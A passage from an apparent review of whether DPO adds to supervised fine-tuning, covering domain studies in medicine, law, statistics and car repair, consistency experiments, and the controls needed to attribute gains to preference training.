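DPO produced these gains but took two to four times as many GPU-hours as SFT, partly because each DPO training example contains two answers. A thousand steps of training on summaries took about 50 minutes with SFT and 160 minutes with DPO.

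### What the clinical gains may reflect

Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple associations between words, which is enough for rule-based classification, while DPO gives the model a "deeper comprehension" by contrasting good and bad answers. They did not test comprehension separately from scores, so this is a conjecture. The exam pairs contained only final answers, with no reasoning for the model to imitate, and the physicians marked only whether the final answer was right.

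How much DPO helps may depend as much on the room SFT left for improvement as on the complexity of the task. On urinary infections, both models already scored 0.97 or higher after SFT, so DPO could add almost nothing. On urgency triage, which Savage and colleagues class as a complex task, Mistral started at 0.88 and gained nothing from DPO, while Llama 3 started lower and improved.

The triage result is also puzzling because the rejected answers gave the model no information about triage beyond what it had in SFT. Each decision has only two possible labels, so the right label determines the wrong one. Yet SFT barely raised Llama 3's score for deciding who should reply, from 0.55 to 0.58, while DPO raised it to 0.74 with the same messages and chosen labels. The improvement must have come from the way DPO uses the labels, from the extra training, or from better settings.

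The obvious alternative explanation is that more SFT would have produced the same improvement, but this is not certain. Savage and colleagues trained each model for the number of steps at which its error on held-out examples levelled off. If SFT had stopped helping by then, continuing it might have achieved little. However, error on held-out text is only a rough guide to the accuracy of decisions. The team also tuned more settings for DPO, trying three values of beta as well as four learning rates. A continued-SFT arm would have shown how much these differences mattered.

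The summary scores need more caution than the others. GPT-4 wrote the chosen summaries and then graded the results, so a model could score higher by writing more like GPT-4, even if physicians didn't find its summaries more useful. SFT also trained the models on GPT-4's summaries, but DPO additionally pushed them away from Llama 2's style. DPO's gains over SFT were only 0.13 and 0.10 on a five-point scale. The exam results are more convincing because physicians marked the answers against an independent key.

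All the test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so the study shows improvement on new questions of the same kind, such as further exam questions or messages to the same clinics. It gives one score per model for each outcome and does not show whether either model would answer a question the same way twice.

### Infertility care: one stable average and one collapse

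A later hospital study had much less favourable results. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) used 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China, holding back 821 for testing. For each record, the model had to explain its reasoning and make five decisions: the type of infertility, an initial diagnosis in free text, a treatment strategy, a regimen for stimulating the ovaries, and a starting dose of hormones. In the training examples, the hospital's doctors made the decisions and GPT-4o drafted the reasoning.

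Liu and colleagues trained OpenBioLLM-8B, an open medical model, with SFT for ten passes over the data. They compared the resulting model with three variants built on it. The first was trained further with DPO. The second was trained further with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to each question and favours those with above-average rewards. The third had no further training but received treatment guidelines in its prompt.

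For DPO and GRPO, the team assembled 1,678 samples from the training records, using the SFT model's answers to find cases it struggled with. Fifty samples came from rare and difficult treatment types, 628 from categories that the SFT model often confused, and 1,000 from a broader mixture of cases, including 300 that the model had already answered correctly. For those 300, a pair that sets the doctors' answer against the model's would contain the same treatment decision and differ only in wording or reasoning.

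| Output | SFT | DPO, one pass | DPO, two passes | DPO, up to ten passes | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility type, accuracy | 92.6% | 92.2% | 72% | 53.6% | 92.6% |
| Treatment strategy, accuracy | 73.8% | 75.0% | 12% | 9.4% | 76.5% |
| Stimulation regimen, accuracy | 63.7% | 60.9% | 38% | 18% | 62.4% |
| Initial diagnosis, at least one match | 87.5% | 41.3% | | | 89.4% |
| Average error in hormone dose (units) | 43.9 | 45.1 | 55.5 | 58.5 | 44.9 |

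After one pass of DPO, average accuracy on the three multiple-category decisions was almost unchanged, at 76.0% against 76.7% for SFT. On treatment strategy, DPO was correct for ten more patients out of 821. GRPO's gain on that decision was more than twice as large, and even that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The average leaves out the initial diagnosis, where DPO made the model much worse. The share of answers with at least one correct diagnosis fell by 46 percentage points, and the share that matched the doctors' full diagnosis fell from 16.1% to 4.6%. The exact figures depend on GPT-4o, which judged the matches, but it also judged GRPO's answers and scored them slightly higher than SFT's.

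Liu and colleagues do not establish why diagnosis suffered most. One plausible reason is that they selected difficult cases by errors in treatment strategy and regimen, not diagnosis. Likelihood displacement may also have contributed, because the lost probability can move to far more wrong answers in a free-text diagnosis than in a choice among 11 treatments. Measuring the probability of the chosen answers would help test this second explanation.

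Longer DPO training made the results worse. The team tried two passes, and then up to ten with early stopping, to check whether DPO had needed more time. Accuracy on treatment strategy fell from 75% to 12% after the second pass. Too little DPO therefore does not explain the weak result, at least with these pairs and settings. These runs do not show whether more SFT would have helped, although the SFT model's validation loss had already stopped improving.

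### What the infertility clinicians judged

The "alignment paradox" in the title concerns GRPO, not DPO. Two reproductive medicine specialists reviewed answers from only the SFT and GRPO models on 100 cases, without knowing which model wrote which. GRPO had the best average accuracy, but the specialists rated SFT slightly higher for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08 out of 5) and feasibility of treatment (4.21 against 4.09). Neither difference was significant after correction.

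When the specialists picked the best of three answers, they chose SFT's in 51.2% of cases, GRPO's in 26.2% and the plan in the patient's record in 22.6%. This does not show that the model's decisions were better than the doctors', because GPT-4o had drafted the reasoning that accompanied the recorded plan, and the specialists may have favoured answers with fuller or clearer explanations. In direct comparisons, one specialist preferred SFT to GRPO 77.5% of the time, but the other did so only 54% of the time. The specialists flagged unsupported statements slightly more often in SFT's answers (18.5%) than in GRPO's (15%).

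Even so, the review gives a reason to distrust automatic scores as a measure of clinical quality. The size of a model's error in the hormone dose barely correlated with how feasible the specialists found its treatment plan. The automatic scores also measure agreement with one hospital's decisions, and doctors elsewhere might reasonably choose a different treatment for the same patient. Nobody has shown whether clinicians would prefer the DPO model's answers to the SFT model's, though the DPO model's collapse on the initial diagnosis makes that unlikely.

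### Statistics: better arithmetic, the same statistics

Zeng and Huang (2026), in *StatLLaMA*, trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B to specialise in statistics. The preference data consisted of 2,382 pairs on statistics, written by Google's Gemini, and 2,393 public pairs on mathematics. They tested the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; ARC, a set of school science questions; and 287 multiple-choice questions from practice tests for AP Statistics, an introductory college-level course.

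Each cell in the table shows accuracy before and after DPO. The models in the first three rows start from the instruction-tuned version of Llama, which is already trained to follow requests, and differ in their SFT data and settings. Those in the last two rows start from the raw version, which is trained only to continue text. Zeng and Huang trained it further on statistical writing before SFT, and in the last row they added general instruction training.

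| Model before DPO | GSM8K (mathematics) | AP Statistics | ARC (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, SFT v2 | 58.5% → 57.9% | 39.7% → 40.1% | 40.4% → 40.3% |
| Instruction-tuned, SFT v3.3 | 53.6% → 57.2% | 41.5% → 41.5% | 36.8% → 41.1% |
| Instruction-tuned, SFT v3.4 | 54.6% → 59.0% | 41.1% → 41.5% | 40.6% → 41.8% |
| Raw, SFT | 33.9% → 27.9% | 26.1% → 26.5% | 43.5% → 43.3% |
| Raw, instruction training, SFT | 36.5% → 27.0% | 25.8% → 26.1% | 43.5% → 43.2% |

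DPO barely improved scores in statistics, the domain the model was meant to learn. In four of the five runs, the model got one more of the 287 questions right after DPO, a gain of 0.35 percentage points, and in the other run it gained nothing. SFT had raised the score more, from 37.6% for the instruction-tuned model before any specialist training to between 39.7% and 41.5% for the SFT versions in the table.

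The larger gains were in mathematics and science, where SFT had hurt performance. The instruction-tuned model scored 64.4% on GSM8K and 43.6% on ARC. SFT v3.4 lowered these scores to 54.6% and 40.6%, and DPO recovered less than half of the loss in mathematics and about two-fifths of the loss in science. Zeng and Huang credit DPO with restoring general abilities while preserving expertise. But half of the preference pairs were about mathematics, so DPO also gave the model new practice in one of the tested skills.

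The two raw models lost mathematical accuracy after DPO. Zeng and Huang think the models could not follow instructions well enough to learn what separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones. That fits the usual advice to apply DPO only to a model that can already produce good answers. But it does not explain the result for the last model, which had received general instruction training and still lost more than nine points on GSM8K.

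Further training can easily erode these gains. In the final stage, one full pass of fine-tuning the best DPO model on statistics questions and answers lowered all three scores, with GSM8K falling from 59.0% to 56.3%. A much shorter run of 150 steps left the mathematics and statistics scores nearly unchanged. Because this fine-tuning came after DPO and used different data, it does not show what would have happened if SFT had continued in place of DPO.

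### Car repair: general preferences for a specialist model

In *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, Kumar, Amin and colleagues (2025) describe DiagnosticSLM, a 3-billion-parameter model for diagnosing car faults. They first trained Llama 3.2 3B on 206 million tokens of automotive text, then used SFT on about 20,000 automotive examples and 52,000 general ones. For DPO, they used UltraFeedback, a public collection of general-purpose preference pairs, because they had no automotive pairs.

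On 876 multiple-choice questions about car repair, accuracy rose from 44.4% after SFT to 45.3% after DPO, a net gain of eight questions. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that preference training adds value, but a difference this small could easily be chance. It would be statistically significant by a standard test only if DPO had changed no more than about a dozen results in all, such as ten from wrong to right and two from right to wrong.

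The finished model was also biased against option D. It chose D only 76 times, although D was correct 185 times, so it must have missed at least 109 of those questions. Better training should have removed this bias, but DPO on general preference pairs did not. DPO took about 144 GPU-hours, compared with 47 for SFT. Kumar and colleagues plan to repeat the DPO stage with automotive pairs, which would show whether the general pairs were the problem.

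### Law: learning the categories or choosing between answers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LegalDrill*, built preference pairs from a small model's mistakes. A stronger model, either GPT-4o or Qwen3-30B, examined the small model's answers to legal questions and described each error in general terms, such as ignoring a time limit. It then wrote a rejected answer that made the error and a chosen answer that corrected it. The team kept only pairs where the small model rated the faulty answer higher. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters with SFT on the chosen answers, then with DPO on the pairs.

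Li and colleagues found that the DPO models were more accurate than the SFT-only ones in every setting they compared. The two stages together sometimes produced large gains, such as raising the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 79% to 96% on questions about consumer contracts. But all the tests had yes-or-no answers, for which accuracy can be misleading. When GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, the same model's accuracy on a test about privacy policies rose from 47% to 60%, while its F1 score fell from 0.45 to 0.31. GPT-4o scored 67% on that test with an F1 of only 0.30, so training on its pairs may have given the small model the same weakness along with the higher accuracy.

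Two other legal studies compared SFT and DPO as alternatives and reached opposite results. *LexChain* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained three models with about 8 billion parameters each to analyse Chinese civil cases about injury and damage. The chosen answers were structured analyses that DeepSeek-V3 built from court judgments, and the rejected answers came from the untrained models. SFT on the chosen analyses beat DPO on all three models, by 2.2, 4.2 and 6.8 points out of 100.

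The difference was largest in naming the type of dispute, where the answer had to match the court's own category. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.8 before training, 48.0 after SFT and 15.7 after DPO. When a model rarely produces the correct category, SFT teaches it directly. DPO can train the model to prefer the correct category over a wrong one, but this does little if both start out very unlikely. The comparison was not entirely even, because Xie and colleagues matched the number of training steps but used 16 cases per step for SFT and only eight for DPO.

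DPO improved accuracy far more than SFT in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), which trained models to judge legal answers. Both methods used the same data, settings and computing budget. On one test of 373 examples, SFT improved accuracy by 3.5 points and DPO by 15.9. On another, with 156 examples, the gains were 1.9 and 35.3 points. This is good evidence that the amount of training alone did not produce DPO's advantage. However, the models had to prefer the better of two answers, which is very close to what DPO trains a model to do. An advantage in judging answers may not carry over to writing them, and neither arm applied DPO after SFT.

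### Radiology and finance: faults that SFT can teach

The quality of the example answers can also determine which method looks better. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) compares models that write reports on chest X-rays. The SFT model matched the wording of the radiologists' reports most closely, so it would have looked best on text similarity alone, but it detected the three findings of interest less reliably than the original model. The radiologists' reports sometimes left findings out, and SFT had taught the model to leave them out too. DPO improved detection without reducing the overlap in wording relative to the original model.

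In finance, DPO's main benefit was to fix a different side effect of SFT. *LLMs Meet Finance* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to pick out names and other entities from financial text. After SFT, the model tended to repeat itself, and 54.7% of its answers ran too long. One round of DPO cut that share to 8.6%, and a second cut it to 1.7%. Over the two rounds, one task score fell from 0.62 to 0.60 and another rose from 0.40 to 0.56. Some apparent gains in domain knowledge may therefore come from models stopping in time to give a usable answer.

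### How the domain studies compare

DPO helped most clearly where SFT had left room for improvement and the preference pairs closely matched the test, as with the medical exam questions. General pairs did little for car repair. Matching pairs did not always produce clear gains, though. Two exceptions were infertility care, where the pairs came from the same hospital as the test cases, and StatLLaMA, where half of the pairs were about statistics. Researchers have also used preference pairs in formal logic, as in *Sequent-Prover*, and in Islamic ethics and counselling.

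The table covers the studies in clinical medicine, infertility care, statistics, car repair and law that applied DPO after SFT, plus *LexChain*, which compared the two methods separately. Gains are in percentage points unless marked otherwise.

| Study and domain | Model size | Source of pairs | Gain over SFT | Control for extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage and colleagues, clinical medicine | 7B and 8B | Answer keys and physicians' labels against wrong answers; GPT-4 summaries against Llama 2 summaries | Reasoning +7 to +8; summaries +0.10 to +0.13 out of 5; who replies +0.08 to +0.16 F1; urgency −0.02 to +0.12 F1; urinary infection −0.03 to 0 F1 | None |
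| Liu and colleagues, infertility care | 8B | Hospital records and the SFT model's answers | Treatment strategy +1.2; regimen −2.8; initial diagnosis −46.2 | No extra SFT; longer DPO lowered scores |
| Zeng and Huang, statistics | 3B | Gemini-written statistics pairs and public mathematics pairs | Statistics 0 to +0.35; mathematics −9.5 to +4.4 | None in place of DPO |
| Kumar and colleagues, car repair | 3B | General-purpose pairs from UltraFeedback | +0.9 | None |
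| Li and colleagues, law | 0.6B and 1.7B | A stronger model's faulty and corrected answers | Higher accuracy in every setting compared | SFT-only comparison, without extra SFT |
| Xie and colleagues, Chinese civil law | About 8B | Analyses built from court judgments against untrained models' answers | DPO alone scored 2.2 to 6.8 points below SFT | Similar number of steps, but fewer cases per step for DPO |

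## Does DPO make answers steadier across repeated runs and rewordings?

In one study of repeated runs, models gave correct answers more consistently after DPO than after SFT alone. But SFT had already produced most of the improvement in the two smaller models, and at the one model size tested, more SFT worked as well as DPO. Results for other kinds of consistency vary. DPO improved the match between a model's answers and its explanations, whereas SFT made it worse, and DPO usually did more than SFT to make answers agree across languages. SFT alone was enough to make a model steadier across small changes in wording.

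### An agent that checks its reasoning with a solver

The agents that Ganguly and colleagues trained for *Sequent-Prover* have up to ten turns to consult the logic solver Z3 and revise their programs before they answer. To prove a conclusion, an agent gives Z3 the premises together with the negation of the conclusion. If these cannot all be true at once, the conclusion follows.

In one test question, Tom rents a home only if the deposit is below $1,500, and the model must decide whether he will rent one where the deposit is at least $2,000. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model used Z3 to check only whether Tom might not rent. Z3 confirmed that this was possible, and the model answered "uncertain". The trained model also used Z3 to check whether Tom could rent. Z3 showed that he could not, and the model correctly answered "false".

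The training problems came mainly from three collections: puzzles from the US law school admission test, formal logic problems, and grid puzzles about who lives in which house. A teacher model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, attempted each problem at least three times. This produced 10,785 accepted attempts, 2,995 rejected ones, and 464 that had the right answer but weak formal support. After SFT on the accepted attempts, the team ran DPO at a beta of 0.1, using the weakly supported and rejected attempts as the worse answers.

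They tested the models on 7,254 problems from 37 collections, with four attempts at each problem and the same temperature throughout.

| Model size | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, SFT | Accuracy, DPO | pass^4, untrained | pass^4, SFT | pass^4, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 85.6% | 96.0% | 97.0% | 64.1% | 89.2% | 91.7% |
| 9B | 94.8% | 97.2% | 97.7% | 85.8% | 92.3% | 93.4% |
| 27B | 99.1% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 97.7% | 97.1% | 98.6% |

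In the 4B model, SFT raised pass^4, the share of problems solved in all four attempts, by 25 percentage points, and DPO added another 2.5. In the 9B model, SFT added 6.5 points and DPO added 1.1. In the 27B model, SFT slightly lowered pass^4, but DPO more than made up the loss. DPO also cut the share of problems that the 27B model failed at least once from 2.9% to 1.4%.

Ganguly and colleagues give no margins of error for DPO against SFT. A rough calculation that treats the problems as independent gives a standard error of about half a point for the 4B difference, so luck in sampling the answers is unlikely to explain it. Repeating the training might still give a different gap. In a separate comparison in the paper, the 4B gain averages only 0.8 points over shared datasets, but the results by task type add up to 2.5. At 9B, about half of DPO's improvement came from three collections of spatial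 puzzles, which supplied only 8% of the problems.

Testing a model with four attempts per problem can make it look steadier than it would be in heavy use. On a smaller set of 180 problems, the trained 4B model had an average accuracy of 86.9%, but its pass^4 was 74.3% and its pass^16 was 57.2%, meaning that it failed at least once in 16 attempts on more than two-fifths of the problems. Training still helped a great deal, as the untrained model's pass^16 was 13.9%.

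### Which problems became steadier

Ganguly and colleagues also sorted the problems by how often the untrained 4B model had solved them. It solved 4,660 in all four attempts, 2,379 in one to three of them, and 215 in none. After both training stages, the model solved 86.7% of the middle group every time. This fits the idea that preference training mostly strengthens abilities a model already has, although SFT also produced much of the improvement here.

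Some of this movement would have happened without training. A model that solves a problem 90% of the time has a 66% chance of solving it in all four attempts, so retesting the untrained model would also have moved many problems from the middle group to the top one. Comparing SFT with DPO avoids this difficulty because both versions start from the same groups. In the 9B model's middle group, SFT made 75.3% of problems fully reliable and DPO made 78.7%. In the 27B model's middle group, SFT made 53.6% fully reliable and DPO made 71.9%, but that group held only 153 problems.

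Most of DPO's advantage over SFT came from problems that the untrained models had solved every time, rather than from those where their answers had wavered. SFT made the models less reliable on some of the problems they had always solved, and DPO reduced these losses. After SFT, the 4B model still solved 94.2% of them in all four attempts, compared with 96.5% after DPO. The published rates imply that DPO made the 4B model fully reliable on about 180 more problems than SFT did, and that the untrained model had always solved about 110 of these. The figures were about 50 out of 80 for the 9B model and 80 out of 110 for the 27B model.

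DPO made the agents' answers more consistent but left their programs slightly more varied than SFT alone did. Ganguly and colleagues measured how much the structure of the programs varied between attempts at the same problem, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. For the 4B model, this variation fell by 0.023 after SFT alone and by 0.019 after SFT and DPO. The larger models showed the same ordering. The extra variation does no harm if the different programs are all valid translations of the problem.

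DPO had a larger effect on the formal support behind the answers. Compared with SFT, it raised the share of attempts that combined a right answer with an acceptable program by 3.6 to 5.0 points, depending on model size. An acceptable program had to get a result from Z3, contain more than empty statements, and include at least a quarter of the main words in the problem. The preference pairs trained the models to do this, since the rejected attempts included right answers with weak support. But the team used the same criteria to select the training data and to grade the models, and a program can include the right words without representing the problem correctly.

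### More SFT with the same computing

To check whether extra training alone could explain DPO's gains, Ganguly and colleagues trained another 4B model with more SFT instead of DPO, using the same amount of compute. They tested it on 200 problems from each of five difficult collections.

| 4B model | Average accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.5% | 71.5% | 40.9% | 57.2% |
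| SFT, then DPO | 60.3% | 71.8% | 43.9% | 61.1% |
| SFT, then more SFT | 59.1% | 70.0% | 44.0% | 62.9% |

DPO and continued SFT each solved about 440 of the 1,000 problems in all four runs (pass^4), differing by a single problem. DPO solved 718 at least once (pass@4), and continued SFT solved 700. Continued SFT had higher stability (pass^4 divided by pass@4) only because its pass@4 was lower. DPO's 1.2-point lead in average accuracy is more meaningful, though small.

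With 1,000 problems, each pass^4 score has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the methods could still differ by a few points in either direction. The choice of pairs mattered about as much as the choice of method. When the team treated accepted, weak and rejected attempts as three separate preference levels, DPO reached a pass^4 of only 41.9%.

Continued SFT helped even though the SFT loss had levelled off before this stage began. More SFT might therefore also have helped in the clinical comparison by Savage and colleagues, where the loss levelled off in a similar way.

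Ganguly and colleagues call the five collections "held-out", meaning that none of them supplied training data, although one of them, like one of the training collections, comes from the law school admission test. The control therefore compares the two methods on unfamiliar datasets, but does not test whether DPO would have done better on new problems from the training collections. In the 180-problem test described earlier, "held-out" means only that the problems were new, because two of the six collections had also supplied training problems.

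The control scores are also far below the main results. Three of the five collections are the spatial ones, where the DPO model's pass^4 was 70.8% in the main test. Even if it had failed every problem in the other two, its average would have been 42.5%, almost the 43.9% in the control. The team must have used harder problems or different settings for the control. The comparison between methods is still fair if all the models faced the same conditions, but the gains may differ in size in the main test.

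The control also does not cover the larger models. It would be most informative at 27B, where SFT had lowered pass^4 and DPO then raised it. More of the same SFT might have lowered pass^4 further or reversed the loss.

### Small changes in an instruction

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested sensitivity to wording with 541 groups of ten closely related instructions. Each group starts from an instruction that a program can check, such as writing a blog post about sleep in at least 400 words. Three variants reword it, three add a harmless extra requirement, and three change the task slightly, for instance by asking for around 450 words. A model passes a group only if it follows the original or adjusted requirement in all ten cases. The models always chose the most likely next token, so random sampling could not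 have caused the failures.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, followed 95.9% of the original instructions but passed only 78.4% of the groups. Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller open model, followed 58.0% and passed 22.2%. Rewording caused only part of GPT-5's drop, since it passed 90.4% of groups that contained just the original and its three rewordings. Some failures followed small changes to the task. Raising a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could turn many of Qwen3-8B's passes into failures.

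Dong and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with SFT on two datasets, for 312 steps each. One was Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The other contained new variants of the instructions on which the test was based, with answers from the larger Llama 3.3 70B that had passed the check. Training on Alpaca slightly lowered the share of groups that the model passed, while training on the variants raised it steadily, to above 45% after 200 steps.

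SFT can therefore make a model steadier across small changes in an instruction, without using rejected answers, if the training data contains such changes. The gain may not extend far, because the training and test instructions were variants of the same originals, and the team removed only exact copies. In the warfarin example, this would be like training on several versions of the co-trimoxazole question and testing on others. Comparing two SFT runs also cannot show whether a preference stage would add anything.

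A team with an automatic checker can also improve consistency without training. Dong and colleagues let Qwen3-4B try each instruction three times and counted the instruction as followed if any answer passed. Scored this way, the model overtook Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model in their main test. The method works for word counts and formats, which a program can check, but a hospital has no comparable program for medical advice.

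### Answers and the explanations that follow them

A model can also be inconsistent within a single reply, choosing an answer for one reason and giving another in its explanation. To look for this, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, estimated which words in a question most influenced the model's answer and which most influenced its explanation. Their main method, LIME, blanks out different words hundreds of times and records how the probability of the model's output changes. They then compared the two word rankings with a correlation score, which is 100 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −100 for opposite ones.

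For each multiple-choice question, the model being trained wrote five explanations of its answer. The highest-scoring explanation became the chosen response in a preference pair, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. The team applied DPO directly to already instruction-tuned Llama models, without first running SFT themselves. For comparison, they trained Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on only the chosen explanations.

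| Llama 3.1 8B on commonsense questions | Before training | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of five explanations | 18.2 | 10.7 | 20.6 |
| Lowest score of five | 5.0 | −3.5 | 7.9 |
| Accuracy of answers | 70.3% | 71.5% | 69.7% |

DPO raised the score, while SFT lowered it, even though SFT trained the model on its own best-scoring explanations. Admoni and colleagues conclude that the contrast with rejected explanations is essential. This comparison supports their conclusion better than most would, because it is hard to see why more SFT would have helped when SFT lowered the score. A lack of contrast could explain why SFT failed to raise the score, but it does not obviously explain such a large fall. The comparison also covers only one model, one dataset and one way of measuring influence.

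DPO raised the average score by only 2.4 points, and it remained low. In a check on Qwen2.5-7B, the lowest of the five scores barely changed, from 10.83 to 10.87. Higher scores did not go with better answers. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored almost the same on questions it got right (18.6) as on those it got wrong (18.2).

Some of the improvement carried over to related datasets. The team trained models on commonsense questions or easy school science questions, then tested them on a second commonsense set and on harder science questions. The average score rose by 1.5 to 2.6 points in every combination. The 8B model's accuracy fell by 0.3 to 3.6 points in all four of its tests, but each test set had fewer than 300 questions, so the larger drops amount to about ten questions at most. The transfer tests had no SFT arm.

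The gains mostly disappeared when Admoni and colleagues estimated the influence of words using the model's gradients instead of LIME. Gradients measure how sensitive the model's output is to each word. The two methods picked the same best explanation out of five only about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%, which is the agreement expected by chance between two unrelated rankings.

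Admoni and colleagues argue that DPO did more than exploit quirks of the measurement, because a second similarity score, not used in training, also improved. But that score relies on the same estimates of influence as the first, so its improvement is not evidence that those estimates are right. DPO made answers and explanations more consistent as measured by the method used to select the preference pairs, but the explanations may or may not have become more honest.

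### The same question in two languages

Translation is a more demanding kind of rewording. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, developed a method called Direct Consistency Optimisation (DCO) to make a model's answers agree across languages. DCO needs neither preference pairs nor an answer key. It uses a question x and its translation x′, along with possible answers y and their translations y′, and trains the model towards

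π*(y | x), proportional to π_ref(y | x) × π_ref(y′ | x′)^w.

The weight w sets how much influence the other language has. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time in English but only 40% of the time in Swahili, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. With w = 1, the right answer scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and the wrong one 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so after training the model would answer correctly 86% of the time in both languages. If it had given the wrong answer 90% of the time in English, the same calculation would have made that answer more likely in Swahili.

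Like DPO, DCO starts from an objective that penalises moving away from the reference model, and uses that objective's exact solution to avoid sampling new answers during training. DCO combines the probabilities the model already assigns to answers in each language, rather than learning from labels that mark one answer as better than another, as DPO does. It can therefore make answers agree across languages without any information about which is correct.

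Liu and colleagues compared the methods on general-knowledge questions in 12 languages. SFT used the correct answers, and DPO paired each correct answer with a random wrong one. The consistency score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how similarly the model ranks the possible answers in different languages, with most weight on the top choices. The table shows the score before training and the change after each method.

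| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | DCO | DPO, then DCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.6 | +0.6 | +12.3 | +10.6 | +13.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6 | +0.6 | +6.5 | +6.5 | +10.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.1 | −0.2 | +3.0 | +2.7 | +4.4 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 72.2 | +3.5 | +1.3 | +5.3 | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.9 | +4.3 | +10.1 | +9.4 | +13.8 |

DPO improved consistency more than SFT in four of the five models. In the fifth, Aya Expanse, both SFT and DCO did better than DPO. DPO also raised accuracy in languages other than English by 2.5 to 13.9 points, compared with 0.5 to 6.7 for SFT, so the models were not just giving the same wrong answers more often.

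This is weaker evidence for preference pairs than it appears, because the learning rate for SFT was a tenth of that for DPO. The learning rate controls the size of each training step. The best rate differs between methods, so equal rates would not guarantee a fair test, but SFT barely changed three of the models, as one would expect if its steps were too small. DPO also started from the original models, so the results do not show what it would add after SFT.

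DCO's gains extended to other subjects. After training on 390 questions about high-school microeconomics, Qwen2.5-14B became 10 to 11 points more consistent on anatomy, medical genetics and two levels of mathematics. Its accuracy in languages other than English rose by 3.8 to 12.4 points. All these tests were multiple choice with four lettered options, so part of the improvement may come from the model handling that format better in other languages. The experiment did not include DPO or SFT for comparison.

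The weights matter when a model is much weaker in one language. With equal weights, training on English and Swahili raised accuracy in Swahili by 2.3 points but lowered it in English by 4.8. When Liu and colleagues let English influence Swahili far more than Swahili influenced English, accuracy rose by 4.2 points in Swahili and held steady in English. They suggest that the same method could align a model's answers to paraphrases within one language, but they have not tested this. It would address the problem that Dong and colleagues measured.

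### Where preference pairs made the difference

All four kinds of consistency improved with training, but only the study of explanations gives good reason to attribute the improvement to DPO's use of rejected answers. In that study, SFT on the same chosen explanations made the consistency score worse. However, the study compared SFT and DPO as alternatives rather than in sequence, and the score is a weak indicator of whether an answer is correct.

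In the only equal-compute comparison here, DPO showed no advantage over more SFT in pass^4 across repeated runs. On that evidence, a team training a 4B model could reasonably prefer more SFT, which needs no rejected answers, unless DPO's small gain in average accuracy justified collecting them. The case for DPO is stronger at 27B because SFT had made the model less steady, but there is still no control. The language results also favour DPO, and repeating them with a properly tuned learning rate for SFT would show how much of DPO's lead is real.

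## How much of the gain would more supervised fine-tuning have produced?

More SFT produced nearly all of DPO's gain in some experiments and none of it in others. When Pan and colleagues gave an already fine-tuned model more SFT on good answers, its score on a test of chat quality rose 93% as much as it did with a form of DPO. Other teams found that more SFT on the answers DPO used as the chosen ones left the model about the same or made it worse, while DPO improved it. The outcome seems to depend on how much the model can still learn by imitating those answers, which can differ between measures for the same model.

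### Rival explanations and their controls

A DPO stage changes several things at once. Suppose the pharmacist's team adds one, and the model's accuracy on drug questions rises by five points. The contrast between good and bad answers may have caused the rise, but so may any of the following.

| Other explanation | How it could arise | Control |
|---|---|---|
| More training | The DPO model has simply trained for longer | Continued SFT with the same amount of computing |
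| New good answers | The chosen answers contain advice that the SFT examples lacked | SFT on the chosen answers |
| New prompts | The pairs cover antibiotics that the SFT stage left out | The same prompts in both arms |
| A stronger teacher | A larger model wrote the chosen answers | SFT on the same teacher's answers |
| Changed style or length | The grader gives longer answers higher marks | Length-controlled scoring, or a grader that checks only facts |
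| Chance | This training run happened to go well | Several training runs with different random seeds |

Comparing DPO with continued SFT on the chosen answers removes differences in training time, answers, prompts and teacher. For this, the two arms should match in total compute rather than in number of steps, because a DPO step uses more compute than an SFT step. Each arm also needs its own well-tuned learning rate.

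Another control keeps the prompts, answers and compute the same but swaps the labels, so that DPO trains the model to prefer the worse answers. If the score still rises, something other than the preferences must be raising it. This control cannot show whether DPO beats SFT, because swapping the labels changes both which answers the model learns to favour and which it learns to avoid.

Checking whether the gain came from chance requires repeating the training with different random seeds. The seed sets the order of the training examples and other arbitrary choices, and changing it can give a noticeably different model. Asking one trained model the same questions several times shows how steady its answers are, but not whether a second DPO run would bring the same gain.

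### When DPO is almost the same as SFT

Pan and colleagues proved that DPO does nearly the same thing as SFT on the chosen answers when those answers stay fixed and the model being trained writes a new rejected answer at every step.

The proof uses the fact that penalising a model's own random samples has no effect on average. Suppose the model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. A small step that penalises A lowers A's score by 0.3 units, and one that penalises B raises A's score by 0.7 units. The average change in A's score is therefore 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The same cancellation happens with any number of answers, because their probabilities add up to 1.

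The penalties cancel only if every pair counts equally. DPO's weights start out equal and stay nearly equal only while the implicit rewards are small. Pan and colleagues therefore assume a small beta and show that the gradient of the DPO loss is then approximately

(β/2) × the gradient of [SFT loss + (β/2) × KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

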